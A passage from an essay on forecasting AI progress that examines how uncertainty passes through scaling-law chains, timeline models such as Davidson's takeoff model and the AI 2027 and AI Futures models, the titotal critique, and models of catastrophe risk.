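*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The paper calculates its uncertainty band using a known floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Estimating the floor as well adds uncertainty, and errors in that estimate are correlated with errors in the curve's slope and height. A forecaster should therefore pass complete sets of fitted parameters to the next model, since sampling the floor and slope separately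 could produce curves that miss the data entirely.

Someone forecasting the average performance of many models can mostly ignore the scatter. But if a milestone arrives when any single model passes a threshold, scatter tends to bring the date forward, because one unusually good model is enough to reach it.

### Which links carry a range

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report put most of its uncertainty into one link, the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It represented this requirement with a broad distribution, a weighted mixture of six estimates. It projected a single path each for the price of computation, algorithmic progress and spending. The probability that transformative AI would arrive by a given year was the share of the distribution that developers could afford by then.

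Fixing those three paths understates the forecast's spread only slightly if their errors are independent, because the most uncertain quantity contributes most of the total variance. If the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude (an illustrative figure) and each of the others has 0.5, the total is 3.1. But all the probabilities depend on the same paths, so an error in one path shifts them together. If affordable compute is one order of magnitude higher than projected throughout, and grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, every percentile of the forecast moves a year and a half earlier.

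Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a shorter chain. They fitted a straight line to predict Elo ratings from release dates, and an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings. The ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers. They fitted the line to only the best models at each time, and the curve to every model with data.

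Pimpale and colleagues estimated ranges by bootstrapping, which means refitting a model many times to random resamples of its data. With 10,000 resamples, they forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They note that the medians of their resampled dates don't necessarily match the forecasts from a single fit to all the data.

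Refitting the curves captures the uncertainty in the curves but not how far a future model might fall from them, so a forecaster would have to add that variation to each draw. The S-curve also assumes that a given Elo rating reflects the same ability over time, although ratings depend on which other models are in the pool.

Whitfill and colleagues used point estimates throughout their forecast. They took OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and converted dollars into operations using the past trend in prices. They then applied one ratio:

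future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

In this forecast, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date from the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The wide interval for algorithmic progress does not affect these dates, because the ratio already combines the effects of compute and algorithms.

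When compute growth slows, milestones that are further away are delayed more. Suppose a milestone is still seven years away at the earlier rate of progress when the slowdown begins. If growth falls to half its earlier rate, the milestone takes 14 years and arrives seven years late. At 60% of the earlier rate the delay is under five years, and at 40% it is more than ten. A modest uncertainty about the slower rate therefore makes the delay very uncertain.

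The ratio is uncertain too. METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2023 than over 2019–2025 as a whole. If compute grew equally fast in both periods, using the later trend would raise the ratio by half. But the paper's test of the link between compute and time horizon, on two families of models, gives weak evidence of diminishing returns. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The paper calls its scenario primarily illustrative. The forecast also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

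### Measured errors in two-step predictions

AI developers can test short chains against results by training small models, predicting how a larger one will score, and then training the larger one. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed an early version that predicts loss from compute, then uses loss to predict the average error on a set of benchmarks.

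Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted individual benchmarks. They trained 16 small models, used them to predict a larger model's loss on the correct answers to each benchmark, and converted the loss into accuracy with an S-curve. They also checked the S-curve separately by giving it the larger model's true loss. These are some of their relative errors for a model with 7 billion parameters:

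| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the true loss | Accuracy from the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low, so their errors added up. On BoolQ, the errors mostly cancelled. A forecaster who knew only the size of each step's error couldn't have predicted whether the errors would add up or cancel.

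The effect of an error in the loss also depends on the slope of the S-curve. Starting from the middle of the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, lowering the loss by 0.05 raises predicted accuracy by about 4 percentage points on MMLU and 11 on HellaSwag. On a flat part of either curve, the same change would barely affect predicted accuracy. In another version of the chain, whose loss also took wrong answers into account, a 4.7% error in the loss on ARC-Challenge led to a 19.5% error in accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter model.

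Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting it through an intermediate step. Averaged over their benchmarks, a simple direct curve had a relative error of 2.0%, while two-step predictions had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a two-step model fitted the training data better than one of the direct curves but extrapolated worse, so a good fit at each step does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

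Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose from about 4 percentage points to more than 30, although predictions got worse on only four of the eight main benchmarks. The two results probably differ because of the amount of data for each parameter, since an extra step helps when it brings in enough data to make up for the error it adds. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the seven parameters of their one-step formula to only 16 finished models, while their separate loss-to-accuracy step could use about 1,400 measurements taken during training. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two parameters per benchmark to many more finished models, and predicted models at most 6.7 times larger in compute.

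The backtests by Pimpale and colleagues support this mixed picture. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the best models of each period:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general score from several benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using Elo as an intermediate step made predictions from compute much worse and predictions from release dates better. The test included few leading models, so the smaller differences may be noise.

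A chain can also fail because one link has no useful data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict how well a large model would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from small models that solved almost none of them. The S-curve was fitted only to near-zero scores, so the chain predicted a score of about zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding stronger models from elsewhere fixed the S-curve, but small errors in the loss still caused large errors in accuracy because the target was near the curve's steepest part. Giving the small models hints, so that they solved some problems, cut the error in the main test to less than 3 points.

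Passing on only an average can lose information, even when the average is exact. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens (words or parts of words), instead of its average loss. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were 44% better on average than those of S-curves based on average loss.

Forecasters can carry uncertainty through these chains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a two-step prediction that uses bootstrap draws to give a range for the final accuracy. It fits a separate loss-to-accuracy curve for each training dataset because the relationship varies between them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, more often than not, no predictable relationship exists. Bootstrap ranges don't account for this possibility because every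 draw uses the same type of curve.

### Mixing several versions of a link

When forecasters can't agree on how to model a link, they can use several versions. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026 for the link between effective compute and the Automated Coder. One version extrapolates METR's time horizon, another extrapolates coding uplift, and a third extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Each gives an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone requires. The forecasters run each version separately and combine the results with weights:

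P(arrival by a date) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities from the three versions and the weights add up to 1. They give uplift the most weight, partly because the uplift that full automation requires is clearer than the required time horizon or revenue. In a simulation, this is equivalent to choosing one version at random for each run, with probabilities equal to the weights.

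A mixture of two forecasts is different from an average of their dates. Suppose one method gives 2028 and another gives 2032, each with a standard deviation of one year, and the forecaster trusts them equally. The mixture and the average of independent draws from the two methods both have a mean of 2030. The mixture has a standard deviation of 2.2 years and only a 16% chance of a date within a year of 2030. The average has a standard deviation of 0.7 years and an 84% chance of a date in that range, even though dates near 2030 are unlikely under either method.

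A mixture also doesn't become narrower when its methods agree, since mixing three identical distributions gives the same distribution. Kokotajlo's three versions produced nearly the same dates, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model's output implied. Agreement would justify that if the methods were independent, but these three share a forecast of effective compute growth, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all of them. An error in the shared forecast or in his general outlook could therefore shift all three dates in the same direction.

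## Published AI forecasts run both ways

Comparing a single run with a simulation is fair only if both use the same milestone, model version and forecaster's inputs. Few published forecasts include such a pair. In those that do, the two central dates differ by a few months to about four years, and the single run's date is sometimes earlier and sometimes later.

### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's biological anchors report. Its model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from software, prices and spending. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including some in AI research and chip design, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model forecasts when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks and how long "takeoff" would last, defined as the time from 20% of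 those tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20% of them would take 10,000 times fewer. Running the model once with all of Davidson's best guesses gives full automation in 2044. Davidson then added the option for developers to make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished AI think for longer, which brought the date forward by about five years, to around 2039. The AI Futures Project quotes 2040 for the model at Davidson's settings, which fits the version with this option.

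The simulation includes the option too, so its median of 2043 should be compared with 2039 or 2040. Propagating the uncertainty therefore moved the central date three or four years later. Comparing the median with 2044 would wrongly suggest that the date had hardly moved.

| | Best-guess run | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | about 2039–2040 | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
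| Length of takeoff | 5 years | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times. Most inputs had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, and half the draws fell on each side of the best guess. But some combinations implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. For those, Davidson kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs, which lowered the median gap between the 20% and 100% requirements from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

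A smaller gap takes less time to cross, which cut the median takeoff from five years to about four. It also tends to delay full automation if the training requirement stays the same, because AI that can do 20% of the tasks then arrives later and has less time to speed up research. This probably explains part of why the date moved later. The simulation also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which cut the median takeoff to about three years. Both changes altered the inputs, so nonlinearity alone does not explain the drop from five years to three.

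The mean date in the full results is 2051.5, but it depends on how the program counted the 11% of runs that hadn't reached full automation by 2100. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of about 2052 if those runs count as 2100, and 2046 or 2047 if they are left out. The program therefore seems to have counted them as 2100, so the mean partly reflects that cut-off.

The takeoff percentiles, however, leave out these runs. Takeoff tends to be slower when AI that can do everything is harder to develop, which is probably the case in many of the missing runs, so the true 90th percentile is likely above 12.5 years.

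The missing range is a much bigger problem than the shifted centre. Davidson also published three single runs without the option of longer thinking. They used training requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ operations and gave 2038, 2044 and 2050. The simulation's 80% interval is more than 70 years wide, but a reader could easily take the 12 years between these results for the uncertainty in the forecast. The three runs change only the requirement and the gap, and the harder cases have wider gaps, which offset some of the delay.

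The simulation's accuracy still depends on its input distributions. When Davidson replaced the distribution for the training requirement with one whose median was about 10³¹, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the 80% interval became 2027 to 2055. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that, with updated growth rates, the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

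GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at its median parameters. That date doesn't belong in a comparison of forecasts, because Epoch AI presents GATE's outputs as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as its own predictions. Epoch AI also warns that the program can fail to solve its equations properly for some inputs. A single run would not reveal such a failure, but Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the result jumps.

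### A limit on computing power

Davidson's inputs also include a forecast of physical computing power, in which three factors increase the compute used in the largest training run. World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, and computation per dollar initially doubles at about the same rate. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest run triples each year once investors have recognised AI's value.

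Together these multiply compute by about 4.8 a year, within the fourfold to sixfold growth seen since 2010. But the share of chips can't exceed 100%, and in practice it would stop well short of that. Davidson estimated that by 2030 it would have room to grow by only one or two orders of magnitude. After that, growth would come only from spending and prices, and would fall to about 1.6-fold a year.

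Extending the early growth in a straight line on a logarithmic scale ignores this limit. The table compares the two, starting in 2030 and holding the other growth rates fixed:

| Growth in compute | Straight line | Room for 1 order of magnitude | Room for 1.5 | Room for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 108 times | 40 times | 108 times | 108 times |
| After 10 years | 6 million times | 1,000 times | 3,200 times | 10,000 times |

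After ten years the straight line is 600 to 6,000 times too high, while uncertainty about the limit makes only a tenfold difference. The true error would be smaller if computation per dollar improved faster and faster, as Davidson expected.

At three years, a single run using the middle value for the room gives the same result as the straight line, because the share hasn't quite reached its limit. But if the room is equally likely to be anywhere between one and two orders of magnitude, there is a 43% chance that the share has reached its limit by then. In those cases compute is lower than in the single run, and in the rest it is the same.

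### The AI 2027 model and its successor

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. Such an AI could match a company's entire programming staff if the staff were 30 times as large and every member were as good as the best one and worked 30 times as fast. One variant of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon. With every parameter at its median, this variant gives January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially.

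The simulated medians of the model's two variants were 2027 and 2028. One comes from the time-horizon variant and the other from a variant built on benchmark scores and the gaps between them and real work. Both single runs use the time-horizon variant, with different growth curves, so their dates don't correspond to the two medians even though they look like a match. The medians are also rounded to a year, which is too coarse to show whether a single run was off by several months.

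The AI Futures Model replaced this model in December 2025. At Lifland's median parameters, it gives a date of December 2031 for the superhuman coder, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027. The simulated median also moved five years later, so comparing the single runs gave the right size for the change between models, whatever error each run contained. The new simulation still gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date, which comparing single runs would not show.

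The new model's closest pair of forecasts is for the Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker milestone. The model's website originally displayed a run at Lifland's median parameters. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for a Japanese technology site, gives the model's headline dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates appear to come from that run. The AI Futures Project reports a simulated median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder using Lifland's parameters, about half a year earlier than the single run. The simulated 90th percentile is 2062.

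The time between the two milestones, however, is shorter in the single run (three years and two months) than in the median simulation (about five years). The simulation gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year, and a 57% chance that it takes more than three years. With one set of parameters, the single run therefore puts automated coding slightly too late and superintelligence too soon after it.

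These differences can arise even when every input is set to its median, as in the earlier example of two tasks that might each be delayed. Several possible setbacks, each less likely than not, can make the simulated median later than the date from the single run, and several possible speedups can make it earlier.

The AI Futures Model has many inputs of both kinds, including how quickly time horizons accelerate, how much AI already speeds up research and how soon growth in compute slows. Lifland also specified correlations, so in simulations where coding ability improves quickly, research taste tends to improve quickly too. A run at the medians can't represent these correlations. Their combined effect is hard to predict without running the simulation, so the AI Futures Project lists the simulated median and the single-run date separately.

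### The headlines of January 2026

*The Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror* and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a single run taken from the model's website. According to the AI Futures Project, they also treated that run as Kokotajlo's forecast, although it used Lifland's parameters. Other outlets repeated the comparison, including HotNews.ro, which relayed the *Guardian* article in Romania. Its article, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the forecast for superintelligence.

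The forecasts had moved later, but the size of the delay depends on what is compared:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year, then a single run for automated coding | 2027 | May 2031 | about 4 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Single runs for the superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | about 5 years |

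Most of the headlines were about Kokotajlo, and in his case the press comparison overstated the delay by more than half. It also made the earlier forecast seem more confident than it was. All the model-based forecasts in 2025 had 2027 among the most likely years, but AI 2027's three overall forecasts for the superhuman coder had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. Two of them gave at least a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

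A most likely year is an especially poor summary of a scenario with several stages. In an invented example, a milestone takes four stages, each with a lognormal duration that has a median of 6 months and a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms. The most likely length of each stage is 4.2 months, so a writer who always chooses the most likely next step reaches the milestone after 17 months. The most likely total is about 25 months, and the median total is about 27. A scenario in which every stage takes its most likely time is unusually fast because long delays in individual stages are common.

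The reported reasons for the delay were also partly wrong. 一色 attributed it to physical obstacles such as shortages of electricity and chips. But when the AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference between its two single runs, slower expected growth in compute and staff accounted for only about one year. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate all coding, partly because the developers corrected a programming error. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need, and the last from new parameter estimates. The group used single runs because they are easier to reason about than whole distributions.

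### The updates of 2026

New evidence soon moved the forecasts more than the choice between a single run and a simulation had. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR's revised test tasks gave a faster trend than the old ones. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full coding automation, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

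The August update added coding uplift and revenue as alternative ways to estimate the date, and it moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would therefore delay the real dates without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of that at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A company with AI at roughly this level would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human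 researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this level before 2029 at 50%.

One simple model in the November update assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace. It gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether the forecaster includes parameter uncertainty. This two-month difference is small compared with most of those above, although it is a fifth or more of the remaining wait. The choice of model matters more here, since an extrapolation of how much more work Anthropic's staff report doing with AI gives mid-2028.

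Lifland and colleagues also used the full AI Futures Model with its existing distributions, but kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. In these histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining histories tended to have slower growth. This method requires many simulated histories. If a forecaster has only a single run and it doesn't match the new evidence, they have to decide by hand which inputs to change.

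Filtering has weaknesses when the evidence is surprising. If fewer than 4% of simulations pass, the sampling error is at least five times as large as it would be with all of them. The simulations that pass also come from the extremes of the input distributions, where forecasters usually have the least evidence.

The filter also turns METR's uncertain estimate into a point estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's 80% share is measured in logarithms, which gives the 1.7 figure for a doubling, this range implies that AI sped up progress by 1.2 to 2.4 times. Weighting every simulated history by how plausible its speedup is, instead of keeping only those near 1.7, would carry this uncertainty into the forecast. This would probably widen the range of dates and could also move the median.

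Other forecasters reacted more cautiously. The blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputed the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave to AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli thinks growth in experiment compute probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution was smaller than 1.7, and the filter kept simulations that were too fast.

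Tadepalli also objects that METR's evidence covers only part of the forecast. The evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but the forecast also depends on how long an AI that excels at research would take to match experts in other fields. People who expect this to take a long time usually argue that data from those fields would be slow to collect, and METR's findings don't bear on that. A forecaster can therefore move the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier and remain just as unsure how long the next step will take.

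## Uncertainty about the model itself

Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's evidence, but all of these histories came from their model. No amount of sampling can produce a history that the model's equations rule out. A factor that the modeller leaves out has no distribution, so its effect is fixed at zero in every run.

Leaving a factor out of a model can make its range too narrow even when the median is nearly right. In the simulation of Kokotajlo's formula with illustrative ranges, the median wait was 20.9 months and the 90th percentile was 33.3. If there is also a 20% chance that something outside the formula, such as a shortage of training data, doubles the wait, the median rises by about two months and the 90th percentile by about eleven. If the shortage were certain, the whole original range would be too low.

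### Choices made before the sampling starts

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, mostly about the version that extrapolates METR's time horizons. The model drew most of its inputs from lognormal distributions, but titotal objected that some of the most influential choices were fixed before any sampling began.

The model gave a 45% probability to time horizons growing faster than exponentially and most of the rest to exponential growth, so it included some uncertainty about the shape of the growth curve. But every faster-than-exponential run used the same rule, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal fitted this curve and a different accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points, with three adjustable parameters each. The two curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite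 time horizon and the other reached only a few months.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than others. Five of them reached Lifland's required time horizon at dates from mid-2026 to 2035, and the sixth levelled off and never did. titotal endorsed none of them. Even the author of *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, had set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

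The 10% and the starting time horizon of 15 minutes also had no range. This table shows how much these choices matter. It uses the model's median doubling time of 4.5 months and Lifland's required horizon of ten years (20,000 working hours), and ignores any speedup from AI doing research.

| Assumption | Months to reach the required horizon |
|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last (the model's rule) | 37 |
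| Each doubling 5% shorter | 51 |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 28 |
| All doublings equally long | 73 |
| 10% shorter, but starting from 7.5 minutes | 38 |

The shape of the curve affects the forecast most, and the starting horizon hardly matters. titotal thought the starting horizon's small effect was a bad sign. Under the 10% rule, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

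### The reply

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that many curves fit the past data and that they had underdeveloped their case for faster-than-exponential growth. But they now thought such growth deserved a probability above 45%. Besides the argument about infinite horizons, they pointed out that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

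Lifland was still very unsure about the exact rule. As a check, Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the curve those estimates implied. They suggested that the rule was too aggressive at short horizons. The group's next model still used the rule, with a median of 8% instead of 10%, because Lifland found no equally simple function that fitted better. Lifland had also given the percentage a range in an update released around the time of the critique.

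They replied that a range for the starting horizon might be reasonable but would make little difference, and the table supports them. They also argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With that adjustment, starting from 7.5 minutes takes 42 months instead of 38. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite only after about 163 years. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it also means that a simulation shouldn't draw the starting horizon and the doubling time independently.

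titotal had also run the model backwards and found that it implied research speeds before 2025 below what humans would achieve with no AI at all. This turned out to be a programming error. The code was supposed to interpolate the extra speed that AI adds to research, but it interpolated the total speed instead. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it made research 3.1 times as fast as without AI, when the intended figure was 1.9. Every simulated run contained the same error, so the spread of the results gave no sign of it. Fixing it moved the median nine months later.

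The group also made corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together with the earlier fixes, these moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. By contrast, when Lifland and Kokotajlo compared a run at median parameters with the median of the full simulation, the dates were close. In this model, correcting the structure and code changed the central date much more than propagating input uncertainty did.

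The AI Futures Project accepted that the model's range was somewhat too narrow. It also reported that better modelling of how AI automates research had changed its views more than all the new evidence since April. That modelling was the main reason its December model put full coding automation three to five years later than before.

### Adjusting the output by hand

Forecasters who know that their model is incomplete often adjust its output by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median for full coding automation from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The main reasons were possible unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages, which the model didn't represent separately. Lifland had similarly adjusted the AI 2027 model's output from December 2028 to 2030, and later corrections supported that change.

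Omitted factors can also make events happen sooner than the model predicts. Lifland raised the estimated chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the forecast on both sides, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it still hasn't arrived in 2050. Widening the forecast makes sense for someone who suspects an error but doesn't know its direction. Lifland's adjustment shifted the median as well, but the evidence from 2026 moved Lifland's forecasts in the opposite direction.

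In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. This moves about ten percentage points from before 2030 to after January 2035, which roughly doubles the chance of arrival after that date. A forecaster would get roughly the same result by giving the model 86–89% of the weight and the rest to an alternative in which nobody automates coding before 2035. Halstead also allowed for unknown bottlenecks after coding is automated. In a quarter of the simulated runs, AI took at least six months to get from automated coding to matching top experts at nearly everything.

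### Averaging models or reporting several probabilities

Halstead's adjustment amounts to averaging the model with a vague alternative. A forecaster with several explicit models can average their probabilities, as the AI Futures Project does with its three ways of estimating the Automated Coder's date. The standard Bayesian method weights each model by its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data.

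Forecasters often can't tell from the data which model is better. If two curves fit equally well and are equally flexible, their relative weights stay close to whatever the forecaster chose at the start. Giving titotal's six curves equal weight would put half the probability before 2030 and a sixth on "never", but titotal didn't consider them equally likely. The average also leaves out any model nobody has thought of, so the forecaster may still need to adjust it by hand.

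A forecaster who can't justify how to weight different models can report a range of probabilities instead. If one reasonable model gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 45%, the forecast is "20% to 45%". The range shows more of the forecaster's doubt than the 32.5% average, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose that going to law school is worth 10 points if AI doesn't transform the profession soon and −20 if it does, while not going is worth zero. Law school is then clearly worthwhile if the chance of transformation is 20%, very slightly worthwhile at 32.5%, and a mistake at 45%.

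One reader who commented on Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply favoured choosing the option whose worst expected result across the range of models is best. In this example, that rule means staying away. But a single extreme model can determine the answer, so the forecaster still has to judge which models are reasonable. The same reader thought building a probabilistic model was better than building none.

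### Probabilities of catastrophe

The structure of a model matters even more when the event has no precedent. In a second essay, on model structure, Froolow returned to Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe. The original has no dates, so it can't represent a solution to AI alignment arriving in time to prevent a catastrophe. Froolow rebuilt it as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters. To isolate the effect of the structure, Froolow fixed each step's probability at its survey mean and drew only the dates at random from respondents' answers. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

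Comparing median dates would not have shown this. About 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe, although the median date for solving it was 2060 and the median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057. Total risk fell less than AI risk because much of the probability moved to other disasters. Froolow also assumed that a solution would arrive all at once and remove the risk completely. The essay is better evidence that a model's structure affects its estimate than that the risk is 6.7%.

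Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, questioned the structure of Carlsmith's model. In the model, catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, but perhaps avoiding catastrophe requires several things to go right. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is only 26%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 26% if all six steps are required for disaster, and 74% if all six are required for safety.

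Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on numbers like these because there are no comparable past events to count and no theory as dependable as the physics used to estimate asteroid risk. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it at 1% or less. A model can't resolve this disagreement, because it can't estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

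Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Using a common scoring rule, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They assume the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, the number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far too many to collect.

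Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development and want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also work well if it is high, and nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defend numerical forecasts by arguing that people can't avoid relying on some view of timelines. For example, someone who ignores AI when choosing a long course of study is in effect assuming that it is far away. They add that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on, because it could mean either spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 years or taking the short timelines of AI company staff seriously.

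The two pairs disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, and they support forecasting milestones such as test scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They object much more strongly to a probability of extinction than to a date for automated coding, although they warn that vague definitions can make even milestones hard to score.

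### How often the ranges were right

A forecast can miss because its centre was wrong or because its range was too narrow. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) can separate the two because it pairs an easier task with a harder one for each of five kinds of task, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If the forecasts are too slow overall, AI will do more of both the easier and the harder tasks than expected. If they are centred correctly but too narrow, AI will fail at more of the easier tasks and succeed at more of the harder ones than expected. Five pairs are too few to show much, but the same reasoning works for larger surveys.

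Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most who described their background were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. For each question, 111 to 149 respondents also gave a valid 80% range.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
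| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
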